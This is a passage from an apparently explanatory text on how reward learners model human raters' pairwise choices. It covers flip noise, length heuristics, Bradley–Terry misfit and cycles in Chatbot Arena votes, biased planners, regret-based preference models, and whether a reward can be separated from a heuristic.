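The size of the shortfall is more convincing. The team grouped the comparisons by how far apart the score placed the two materials, as a rough measure of difficulty, and predicted the disagreement within each group. With ten groups, the experts disagreed 7.5 percentage points less than predicted on average. In the simulations, each comparison had its real share of votes for the score's choice, or one half if the real share was lower. The shortfall averaged 3.6 points across the 400 simulations and never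 reached 7.5. In the real data, there were also six comparisons on which at least eight experts picked a side and at least 80% of them voted against the score. The simulations averaged about 0.5 such comparisons and never produced more than four.

Mistaken votes could not explain the disagreement either. In a separate set of 3,504 votes, 21% went against the score. The team estimated the flip rate in this set by dividing the comparisons into five parts and testing each part against a reward function fitted to the other four. In one check, which used a cruder measure of the reward gap, the estimate was 30% on held-out votes but only 7% on the votes used for fitting.

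To test whether the estimates were reliable, the team used the score to label 2,714 pairs, so that they knew the correct labels, and then reversed some of those labels at random.

| Labels reversed | Estimated flip rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 27.8% |

The estimates follow the real rate but can be off by several percentage points. The estimate for the experts' votes was 5% (95% interval: 0.8% to 9.2%). Even the top of that range is less than half of the 21% of votes that went against the score.

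The 5% measures departures from a reward function that the team learned from the experts' own votes, so it would not reflect a shortcut that all the experts shared.

Okabe and colleagues treat the experts as more reliable than the score. The score excludes materials whose bands are flat over only a short stretch, including two that physicists had already found interesting. But the test would give the same result if the score were right and the experts shared a bad habit. It shows that the departures from the score have a common cause, but other evidence is needed to tell whether the experts or the score is wrong. A language model that was given the same images agreed with the experts' majority on 25 of the 27 disputed comparisons. This suggests that the experts' criterion is visible in the images, but a shortcut could be visible there too.

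Vision researchers use a general form of this test to compare people with image classifiers. *Error consistency*, which Geirhos and colleagues (2020) describe in *Beyond accuracy*, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement assumes independent errors. The correction is necessary because accurate observers agree anyway. As *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree 90.5% of the time even if their errors are unrelated. For the two raters in the 20-pair example, the expected agreement is 58% and the observed agreement is 85%, so κ is about 0.64. The measure is less useful when errors are rare. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that κ is always zero if one of the two observers never errs, and undefined if neither does.

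Disagreement between raters can also reflect stable differences in taste. Asking the same rater twice helps to separate these from slips. Code each choice as +1 or −1, and let τ be the variance between raters in their average answer to a given pair. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that

disagreement between different raters − disagreement between one rater's repeated answers = τ/2

If half of the raters always pick the longer answer and half always pick the shorter one, two raters chosen at random disagree half the time, but no rater changes their choice when shown the same pair again. If everyone tosses a coin, raters disagree with each other half the time and change their own choices half the time. Comparing these two rates, like other consistency checks, does not detect a shortcut that everyone always follows.

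Few public datasets allow any of these tests. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of raters, could not use the well-known preference datasets PRISM and HelpSteer2, because no two people rate the same item in PRISM and HelpSteer2 provides combined scores without identifying the raters. The study used MultiPref, which has four ratings for each of 10,461 comparisons.

### Whether one reward function can explain the choices

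A second kind of test needs no reference score. It looks for sets of choices that no single reward function could produce, such as the cycles that tallying can create.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows how such patterns can arise from limited attention. In this model, the log-odds of choosing option i over option j are

ℓᵢⱼ = ηᵢⱼ + βᵢⱼ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)

Here R is the reward the rater would assign after careful thought. The default, ηᵢⱼ, is a tendency to choose one option regardless of the reward gap. The attention multiplier, βᵢⱼ, works like the rationality parameter but can vary by pair. It is high when the difference between the options is easy to see and low when it takes effort to find. A nearly even split of choices can therefore mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one contains a serious error that most raters miss.

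Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for each pair are a difference between two rewards. Going around a cycle from A to B to C and back to A, the differences cancel:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, some Bradley–Terry reward function fits them exactly. To construct it, we can set one option's reward to zero and find each other option's reward by adding up the log-odds along any path of comparisons between the two, since every path gives the same total.

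If attention varies between pairs, the sum is usually not zero, and the fitted ranking can be wrong even when most choices on every pair are right. In Xing's example, three options A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. At one strength of attention, the numbers are:

| Comparison | Reward gap | Attention multiplier | Log-odds for the better option | Better option chosen |
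|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The log-odds around the cycle sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no Bradley–Terry reward function fits. A learner that fits one anyway, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, assigns rewards of 0.98 to A, 1.11 to B and 0 to C. It ranks B above A, although A is the best option and wins most of its comparisons with each of the others.

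When raters compare each pair equally often, the fitted rewards rank the options by total wins. If raters make 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins about 60 against B and 60 against C, for a total of 120. B wins 40 against A and 88 against C, for a total of 128. B ranks above A because raters see C's weakness more easily when they compare C with B than when they compare it with A.

A non-zero sum rules out the plain Bradley–Terry model but not flip noise, because random flips also change the log-odds. If A, B and C have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 and 10% of choices flip, the log-odds are about 1.4 for A over B, 1.4 for B over C and 2.0 for A over C. The sum around the cycle is about 0.8 instead of zero.

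Rejecting flip noise requires a stricter condition. Whether choices are never flipped or are flipped at a constant rate below one half, the probability of choosing an option depends only on the reward gap and never falls as that gap grows. According to *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), every model of this kind satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if A has a higher reward than B, A must beat any third option at least as often as B does, a property that *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) also describes. In Xing's example, A usually beats B, so A needs the higher reward, but A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. This violates the condition, so no constant flip rate below one half can produce these results.

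### Cycles in votes on language models

Xing treated each language model as one option and looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. Xing dropped ties, then kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The analysis splits the log-odds into a part that some set of rewards can reproduce and a cyclic part that none can.

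The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds, with more weight on pairs that had more votes. Random variation in the votes also produces some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets from the fitted Bradley–Terry model. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these datasets and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them (p = 0.008).

The result holds when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). It is weaker (p = 0.06) if each tie counts as half a win for both models. No single cycle stands out, so the evidence comes from the overall excess.

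The cause of the cycles is much less clear. The votes combine many prompts and voters, so they may not follow a Bradley–Terry model even if each voter does on each kind of prompt. The test also covers only pairs of models that the website showed often enough. Because Xing's simulations contain no flips, a constant flip rate might explain some of the excess. Xing considers the result consistent with limited attention but not unique evidence for it.

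The misfit is also small. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) used a different test and rejected the Bradley–Terry model on Arena votes (p = 0.001) and on seven sets of game results, including chess and tennis. Yet simple Elo ratings, which give each language model one number, predicted the next Arena vote slightly better than two methods that allow cycles. With enough data, a test can reject a model that is still good enough for prediction. It matters more for reward learning that a model can also fit the data perfectly and give the wrong reward.

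### Heuristics that leave no cycles

That happens with any heuristic that works like a fixed bonus for each option. Xing's examples are a taste for concise answers or familiar formats. If the default is ηᵢⱼ = bᵢ − bⱼ and attention is the same for every pair, the log-odds are (βRᵢ + bᵢ) − (βRⱼ + bⱼ). The log-odds then sum to zero around every cycle and also satisfy the stricter condition. The additive push towards longer answers described earlier is a heuristic of this kind, so neither test can detect it.

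The choices of a rater who switches between reward and length may or may not be easy to distinguish from random errors. Suppose that A, B and C again have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, with β = 1, and that the rater picks the longer answer regardless of reward 10% of the time. If B is the longest and A the shortest, the log-odds sum to 0.45 around the cycle. If C is the longest and A the shortest, they sum to only −0.03, and distinguishing that from zero at two standard errors would take about 55,000 comparisons of each pair. The choices satisfy the stricter condition in both cases.

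Many datasets contain no cycles to test. If raters compare only two answers to each prompt, the comparisons can't form a cycle, which needs at least three answers. Singh and Davidov (2026) prove in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that their tests cannot detect cyclic preferences when the compared pairs form no cycles. They develop these tests mainly for comparisons with numerical results.

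Finding no violation is also weak evidence that there is none, since the dataset may be too small to reveal one. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore reverses the usual test and assumes a violation until the data show otherwise. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Xing's three options meet this condition, so a dataset could pass Toyoda's test and still lead a Bradley–Terry learner to the wrong ranking.

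### Splitting the errors by type of pair

If we suspect a particular heuristic, we can check whether the errors occur where that heuristic would cause them. Under flip noise with a constant rate, each choice is equally likely to be an error. If k of the 20 choices in the running example are errors, the probability that all k are among the 8 conflict comparisons is C(8, k)/C(20, k).

| Hypothesis | Errors in 12 ordinary pairs | Errors in 8 conflict comparisons | Chance that random flips all fall in conflict comparisons |
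|---|---|---|---|
| A: accuracy determines the reward | 0 | 6 | 0.07% |
| B: length outweighs accuracy | 0 | 2 | 15% |

The flip-noise learner favours B, and the errors under B look fairly random, so someone who checked only that hypothesis would find no strong reason to doubt it. With 200 choices in the same proportions, B has 20 errors, all among the 80 conflict comparisons. Random flips would produce that split about once in 460 million datasets, so the check then rejects flip noise under B too.

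The errors could still be random. If the rater values both length and accuracy, the two partly cancel in conflict comparisons, so the reward gaps are smaller and the Bradley–Terry model predicts more errors. Only an error rate above one half would rule this out. If A is true, the rate is 75%, but we can count those choices as errors only if we already know that A is true.

### Simulating data from the fitted model

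A *posterior predictive check* extends this idea to any feature of the data. The learner draws parameter values from its posterior, simulates a new dataset with them, and repeats this many times. If the model is adequate, the real data should look like a typical simulated dataset. *On Bayesian inference for the Extended Plackett-Luce model* (2020), which applies such checks to rankings, traces the approach back to at least 1967.

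In the running example, the total number of errors would look normal in this check, because the learner's flip rate was fitted to that total. A better measure is the difference in error rates between conflict comparisons and ordinary pairs, which is 25 percentage points under B. With a flat prior on the flip rate, a difference at least that large appears in about 8% of datasets simulated under B. This is suggestive but not conclusive. With 200 choices in the same proportions, a difference that large would be extremely rare. For datasets with many options, *Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* (2015) uses the number of times each option beats each other option.

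A failed check shows that something is wrong without providing a better model, and a passed check does not rule out an additive push.

### Comparing a flip model with a heuristic model

The most direct test is to compare how well the random-error model and the heuristic model predict the data. A model's *marginal likelihood* is the probability it gives to the observed choices, averaged over its prior for all unknowns, including the reward parameters. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two models' marginal likelihoods.

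In the running example, let A and B be equally likely at the start, with flat priors on the flip rate from 0 to one half and on the heuristic rate from 0 to 1. If B is true, both models give the 20 choices the same probability. If A is true, the flip model gives them almost zero probability, and the heuristic model gives them 1.4 times the probability it gives them under B. Averaged over A and B, the 20 choices favour the heuristic model by about 2.4 to 1, which is very weak evidence. With 200 choices, the ratio is about 9.5 million to 1.

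The heuristic model has an extra parameter, but that does not guarantee that the data will favour it. If the rater had picked the more accurate answer in all 20 pairs, and the flip rate were fixed at 5%, the data would favour the flip model by about 8.5 to 1. This is because the heuristic model spreads its predictions over many heuristic rates, most of which would have led the rater to choose the longer answer in some pairs.

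*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) points out two limits of the Bayes factor. It gives the odds between two models only if they were equally plausible beforehand, and the model it favours does not necessarily predict new data better. A third limit is that it compares only the models we thought of, so a heuristic model can beat a flip model only because it is less wrong.

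Psychologists have long compared models of individual people's choices in this way. *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions* fits three rules to each participant's choices (take-the-best, a weighted sum and tallying), assuming a constant error rate for each rule, and assigns the participant the rule with the highest likelihood. It classifies participants as guessing if their best-fitting rule needs an error rate of 40% or more. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* uses Bayes factors to choose between heuristics and noisy versions of Bayesian reasoning for each person, and confirms the results by testing the chosen models on held-out responses.

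Whether a test favours random errors or a heuristic can depend on the curve used to model the random error. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalyses experiments by Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether, who had found that a "noisy Bayesian" model, with correct reasoning plus random error, was the best single description of their participants. The reanalysis strongly rejects that model (p = 9.2 × 10⁻¹²) when it uses a logistic curve. The estimates then point to the representativeness heuristic, in which people give too little weight to how likely something was before they saw the evidence. But the same data support the noisy Bayesian model when the curve is based on the normal distribution. The two curves differ little except in the tails, so a comparison between random errors and a heuristic is more trustworthy if it gives the same answer with both.

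## How accurate the model of the rater has to be

A learner that models the heuristic still has to get it roughly right. In the running example with 200 choices, the rater picks the longer answer in 60 of the 80 conflict comparisons. At a 5% flip rate, this corresponds to a heuristic rate of about 78%. Suppose the learner fixes this rate in advance instead of averaging over it:

| Assumed heuristic rate | Odds after 200 choices |
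|---|---|
| 0% (flips only) | 1.4 × 10^51 to 1 for B |
| 25% | 1.2 billion to 1 for B |
| 50% | 1,900 to 1 for A |
| 75% | 58 million to 1 for A |

The learner infers the right reward if it assumes any rate between about 41% and 100%, so it can underestimate the rate by almost half. Below 41% it still infers the wrong reward, but with much less confidence than if it left the heuristic out.

Real biases are harder to describe than this one. Most research on how accurate the model must be uses simulated people, because the researchers then know the true reward. Much of it also uses demonstrations, in which the learner watches a person carry out the task, as in the restaurant walks described earlier. The results may not apply to pairwise choices, because a bias that affects how someone plans a route may not affect how they compare two finished routes.

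### Simulated biases in planning

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrations by people with known biases. They started from the Bellman equation, which describes perfect planning:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the current state, such as a position on a grid, a is an action, and s′ is a possible next state. V(s) is the total reward that a perfect planner can expect from s onwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For each action, the equation adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state and averages over all possible next states. V(s) is the highest of these averages. A computer can solve the equation by starting with a guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing.

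Changing one part of the equation produces a biased planner:

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Better actions become more likely but not certain | Random error, with rationality parameter β |
| Probabilities P | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities P | Good outcomes seem more likely than they are | Optimism |
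| Reward r | Large amounts shrink, and losses can count for more than gains | Loss aversion |
| Adding up rewards | The highest single reward replaces the total | Focus on peak moments |
| Discount factor γ | A lower value | Myopia |
| Number of repetitions | Planning stops after a few steps | Myopia with a fixed horizon |

They also included hyperbolic discounting and varied the strength of each bias.

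The main experiment used 20 small random environments and 64 candidate reward functions. The measure was log loss, −ln(p), where p is the posterior probability that the learner gives to the true reward function, so lower values are better. A learner that spreads its probability evenly over the 64 candidates has a log loss of about 4.2. A confidently wrong learner that gives the true candidate a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores worse, with a log loss of 6.9.

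A learner that treated biased people's errors as random sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their demonstrations and kept its prior. For example, someone on a grid who plans only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is more than four steps away. The learner assumes that they considered both rewards, so it infers that the nearby one cannot be much smaller than the other.

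A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than one that assumed only random errors. Even assuming the wrong kind of myopia helped, such as gradual discounting when the person actually had a fixed horizon.

When the learner knew the bias exactly, biased behaviour could reveal more about the reward than rational behaviour. This happened for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion. In a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever their reward, so the learner's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as for an even guess (1.386). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and this difference lowered the log loss to 0.69.

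A known bias can also make pairwise choices more informative. Suppose the learner wants to know whether an accuracy advantage is worth 1 or 5 to the rater, with β = 1. An unbiased rater picks the more accurate answer 73% of the time if the advantage is worth 1 and 99% if it is worth 5. If the less accurate answer is longer and the rater has a known push of 3 towards it, these rates become 12% and 88%. If the learner initially considers both values equally likely, one choice by the biased rater gives, on average, more than three times as much information about which is correct as one by the unbiased rater. A rater who switches to the heuristic provides no such benefit, because a choice based only on length doesn't depend on the reward.

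Chan and colleagues fixed the noise-only learner's β at 10, which makes an action worth 0.5 less than another about 150 times less likely. Their comparison with that learner therefore doesn't show how much of the harm came from leaving out the bias and how much from assuming too little noise.

### Fitting the noise level

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested what happens when the learner estimates β. Their main experiments on bias also used simulated demonstrations, with some of the same changes to the Bellman equation. They compared a learner that assumed β = 1, one that fitted β to data, and one that knew the full model of the bias.

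The simulated people moved around a grid of coloured squares, and the learner had to infer how much they valued each of four colours. To fit β, it first collected 20 pieces of feedback, five for each of four known reward functions. It then inferred an unknown reward function from five more. The team measured how much the learner lost by acting on its estimate, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than random behaviour.

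Fitting β reduced this loss for myopia and for a focus on peak moments, but not for optimism. For people who were both myopic and focused on peak moments, the average loss was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the full model, with standard errors of around 0.1. In other tests, the full model often still did much better than the fitted β.

There is less evidence for pairwise choices. Ghosal and colleagues simulated only one bias there, myopia, by discounting the later rewards in each path. Even the full model could recover the reward only over a limited range of discount factors, but fitting β helped substantially within that range. Optimism would not affect such comparisons, because it distorts what people expect to happen and both paths are already complete.

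They also ran a study with seven real people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Fitting β improved learning from the demonstrations, which the team had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

Fitting helps partly because overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. If a person chooses an option whose reward is d lower than the best option's, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most exp(−βd). For d = 1, this limit is 37% with β = 1 but only 0.005% with β = 10. If β is too high, a few such choices can rule out the true reward function, whereas a β that is too low mainly makes the learner draw weaker conclusions.

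Both sets of results can hold, in part because Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 and used a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, while Ghosal and colleagues let β adjust and measured the quality of the resulting behaviour. As β approaches zero, the posterior approaches the prior, so a learner that can lower β can avoid doing much worse than if it ignored the data.

The type of bias matters as well. Myopic people behaved somewhat like noisier versions of unbiased ones, and the best-fitting β was similar whatever their reward. For optimists, the best β varied much more with the reward, and when the bias was extreme, no combination of β and reward function came close to reproducing their behaviour. With very strong myopia, many reward functions fitted about equally well, so a good fit didn't identify the true one.

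A learner that marginalises over the noise rate gets part of the benefit of fitting it. But Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from feedback about known rewards. They suggest that a learner could infer β together with the unknown reward, though their experiments don't test this. Inferring the two together can give a very different estimate of β.

In the 20-pair example, a learner could measure the rater's error rate on a calibration set of similar pairs whose correct answers it already knew. It would find a rate of 30%. If it fixed the flip rate at 30%, it would still favour the wrong reward, but less strongly than an uncalibrated learner, which averages over flip rates and so overestimates the rater's reliability. If the calibration set contained only conflict comparisons, the measured error rate would be 75%. A learner restricted to flip rates below one half would then choose a rate close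 to one half, so it would ignore the choices and keep its prior.

### From errors in the model to errors in the reward

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model of the human guarantees a nearly correct reward. They studied a learner that picks the single reward that best fits a set of demonstrations.

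Their first result is negative, and it holds for any environment with a continuous range of actions, any set of demonstrations and any assumed model of the person. They prove that someone could behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still cause a squared error in the learned reward of more than half the largest value possible. This can happen even if every demonstrated action is the one that person was most likely to take.

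In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on an unknown parameter θ. The person follows the assumed model with one exception. If θ is below 0.001, the person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around the one in the data. If that interval is a trillionth wide, the person still picks from it only about once in a thousand choices, so their behavior is hard to distinguish from the model's. Yet the observed number is overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001, and a learner that uses the assumed model misses it.

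Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice. The construction also relies on a continuous range of actions, whereas a pairwise comparison has only two options.

Their second result is positive and depends on two assumptions:

- **A unique true reward:** one set of reward parameters explains the data best when the learner has the correct model of the person. This sets aside the question of whether the data can identify the reward.
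- **Strong log-concavity:** the log-probability of every action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. This must hold for both the person and the model. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, increasing the reward for chocolate must not make them switch to vanilla.

Under these assumptions,

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

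where D is the average KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's, given the true reward. The average covers only the situations that the person encounters.

The bound on the squared error in the reward is linear in D, so to halve the bound on the error itself, the learner needs a model of the rater with a quarter of the divergence.

A model can closely match the rater's behaviour and still produce a substantial error in the reward. Suppose a rater compares two equally accurate answers that differ by one unit in length. The rater gives length no value but has a push of 0.5 towards the longer answer, so picks it 62% of the time. With the true reward, a Bradley–Terry model without the push predicts 50%, so the divergence is only 0.03. If the learner's length weight can range from 0 to 0.5, c is about 0.2 and the bound allows a squared error of up to 0.31. The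 learner estimates a weight of 0.5 instead of 0, a squared error of 0.25.

The theorem does not directly cover Bradley–Terry models with several weights. When a pair differs only in length, for instance, the log-probability of the choice does not change with the weight on accuracy, so it has no curvature in that direction. A varied dataset may provide enough curvature on average, but the theorem assumes it for every action. Hong and colleagues also describe a simple navigation problem that violates this assumption.

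In one study, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model of the person. The simulated people were short-sighted in their planning, had false beliefs about how the environment works, or had too little practice at the task. The researchers also collected demonstrations from ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the learner had to infer the pad's position. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways.

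The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. They then gave the learner a series of models that mixed this behaviour with near-optimal play. As the share of human behaviour in the mix increased, the errors in both the model and the learned reward fell. There was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

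This is encouraging, but the test was favourable because each model in the series moved directly towards the correct one and the reward had only one unknown parameter. In practice, a team improving its model of the rater might correct one bias but leave another that had been cancelling it out, which could make the learned reward worse.

### What people judge when they compare clips

Pairwise choices by real people raise a more basic question, which is what the rater is comparing. If the options are short clips of behaviour, as in the robot videos of Christiano and colleagues, the standard model adds up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by regret, the amount of future reward that the decisions in a clip give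 up. If actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the value of a state under the best possible behaviour, as in the Bellman equation. The probability of choosing clip 1 is then σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

In one illustration, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. The other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened yet. Most people would probably prefer the second, which has lower regret because the car ends up in a much better position.

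To compare the two models, the researchers recruited people online and taught them a delivery game in which a van moves across a grid. Most moves have a negative reward, reaching the destination gives a reward of 50, and hitting a sheep gives −50. Because the researchers set these rewards, they could calculate every clip's summed reward and its regret. After removing participants who had not understood the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

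| Model of the rater | Average loss on held-out choices | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The loss is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice, so lower is better. The regret model fits better, but both models leave much of the behaviour unexplained. Among pairs with the same gap in summed reward, people still tended to choose the clip whose position improved more from start to end.

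With about 180 or more choices, the regret model and the summed-reward model both led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually did slightly better. With between about 18 and 90 choices, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that part, the reward learned with that model led to worse driving than random moves.

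One weakness of the summed-reward model is that adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons of equally long clips, but it can change which behaviour is best. If the van gets a reward of −1 for each step, it should reach its destination quickly, whereas with a reward of +1 it may collect more by never arriving.

### When the wrong model still leads to good behaviour

Training that assumes people choose by summed reward often works well, even though this assumption seems to describe people poorly. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If people choose by regret and the learner assumes summed reward, it learns an estimate of the optimal advantage instead of the reward. The optimal advantage measures how much worse each action is than the best action in the same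 state, so it is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones.

"Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward" proves that an agent that treats the exact advantage as its reward still behaves optimally. The highest total it can get from any state is zero, which it gets by taking the best action every time. When the advantage is exact, the learner can therefore mistake it for a reward and still rank the actions correctly.

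However, some errors in the estimated advantage affect what the agent does. If the agent can leave a state and return to it with a positive total estimated advantage, it will repeat that loop forever. If every such loop has a negative total, it will end the task, even if it should continue.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs with simulated choices in small grid worlds. One agent treated the learned function as a reward and planned ahead, while the other took the action with the highest learned advantage. Their performance differed in only 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent did better in 73 of them. The problem shrank when the training clips included steps after the end of a task, with a reward of zero.

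A length heuristic is different because it can change which answer ranks higher, and reinterpreting the learned numbers does not restore the order.

### Getting raters to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to adapt the raters to the model instead of the model to the raters. Using the delivery game, they tried to get people to choose by either summed reward or regret. Some participants saw the relevant number next to each clip. Others learned to calculate it themselves, then compared clips either in the same game or in a new one about a spaceship. For a third group, only the question changed. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", it asked which path had better immediate outcomes (for summed reward) or reflected better decision-making (for regret).

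| Intervention | Target model | Did choices fit the target better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Summed reward | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
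| Different question | Summed reward | Slightly | Yes |
| Different question | Regret | No significant change | Yes |

The last column gives the team's judgement of how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour, not the result of a statistical test. Each group had about 40 people when the numbers were displayed, but only nine or ten in the other experiments.

Showing raters the regret or summed reward works, but it isn't practical because it requires knowing the reward that the learner is trying to find. Training raters is more realistic but demanding. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. In the new game, participants with no special training followed the regret model more closely than participants trained on summed reward followed the summed-reward model.

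A closer fit between the model and the rater's choices does not always produce a better learned reward. In one result in the table, training people to use summed reward in the same game made their choices match the model better, but the rewards learned from those choices led to good behaviour less often. The team attributes this to the difficulty of identifying the reward from summed-reward comparisons.

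Changing the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, the team asked people which path they would prefer to start with. The team wanted them to consider where the van actually ended up, including any luck. Instead, their answers shifted significantly towards regret, which excludes luck.

### Raters who depart from the model only on hard choices

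A rater may follow the assumed model on most pairs and use a shortcut only when undecided. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated such a rater choosing between pairs of candidates for a scarce resource, such as a kidney. Each candidate had five features, and the rater's true reward was a weighted sum of them.

To test whether a rater is undecided, the model multiplies the gap between the candidates on each feature by that feature's weight. The rater is indifferent if the absolute values of these weighted gaps add up to a small total. The rater is conflicted if the total is large but the gaps mostly cancel, because important features favour different candidates. In the main test, the total had to be below 0.25 for indifference, and the net difference had to be below 25% of the total for conflict.

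Suppose two features each have a weight of 0.5, and one candidate is ahead by 0.8 on the first but behind by 0.7 on the second. The rater is conflicted because the weighted gaps, 0.4 and −0.35, add up to 0.75 in absolute value but leave a net difference of only 0.05.

The learner assumed a Bradley–Terry model with β = 10 and chose informative questions as it went along. All the raters followed that model when they had a clear preference. When undecided, some chose at random, some chose by the most important feature that clearly favoured one candidate (a lexicographic rule), and some picked the candidate most similar to themselves. Flanigan and Si repeated the test with 40 sets of true weights.

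| Rule when undecided | Effect on the learned weights | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | No consistent direction | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important feature | Too much weight on the top feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Most similar candidate | Shift towards the rater's own features | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is the reward lost by using the learned weights to choose among five candidates, as a share of the gap between the best and worst candidate. The worst-case loss is the largest loss on any possible set of candidates, as a share of the largest possible gap.

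The errors in the weights were 14–24% of the maximum possible. When raters used the lexicographic rule, the top feature's weight was 0.13 too high on average (the weights add up to one), and it was too high in 38 of the 40 runs. Raters who favoured people like themselves shifted the weights towards their own features in 35 runs. When raters followed the Bradley–Terry model throughout, the errors were negligible.

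The average losses are small because the learned weights pointed in roughly the right direction, which is enough to pick the best candidate or a close second in most groups. The worst-case losses are more concerning, and they were larger with the coin toss than with the lexicographic rule. A rater who falls back on their most important feature exaggerates something they really value, so the resulting mistakes tend to favour candidates who are strong on that feature, whereas random answers can push the weights in any direction. The learner's fixed β also did not account for the extra noise, so a learner that inferred the noise level might have done better with the coin tosses.

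Flanigan and Si also let raters say they were undecided, and gave the learner a model of when this happens. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2. It was 0.16 for a learner that required a choice every time, even though its raters followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The learner can infer from an honest "I can't decide" that the weighted gaps are small or nearly cancel. The simulated raters reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise, but real people might also use the option to avoid thinking about a difficult choice.

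## Whether choices alone can separate the reward from the heuristic

A learner that includes the right heuristic in its likelihood and collects unlimited choices can still fail to identify the reward, because a heuristic and a value can produce exactly the same choices. Whether this happens depends on the form of the heuristic and on what the learner assumes about the rater.

### A value and a push that appear only as a sum

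In the additive model described earlier, with β = 1, the reward gives length a weight w and the heuristic adds b per unit of length, so length affects the choices only through the sum w + b. With enough choices, we can estimate this sum as precisely as we like. If it is 0.5, the rater may value length (w = 0.5, b = 0), be indifferent to it (w = 0, b = 0.5) or even dislike it (w = −0.5, b = 1). All three have the same likelihood, so the choices don't change their relative probabilities from those in the prior.

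With independent normal priors centred on zero, with standard deviations s_w for w and s_b for b, the learner's estimate of w after unlimited choices is

0.5 × s_w² / (s_w² + s_b²)

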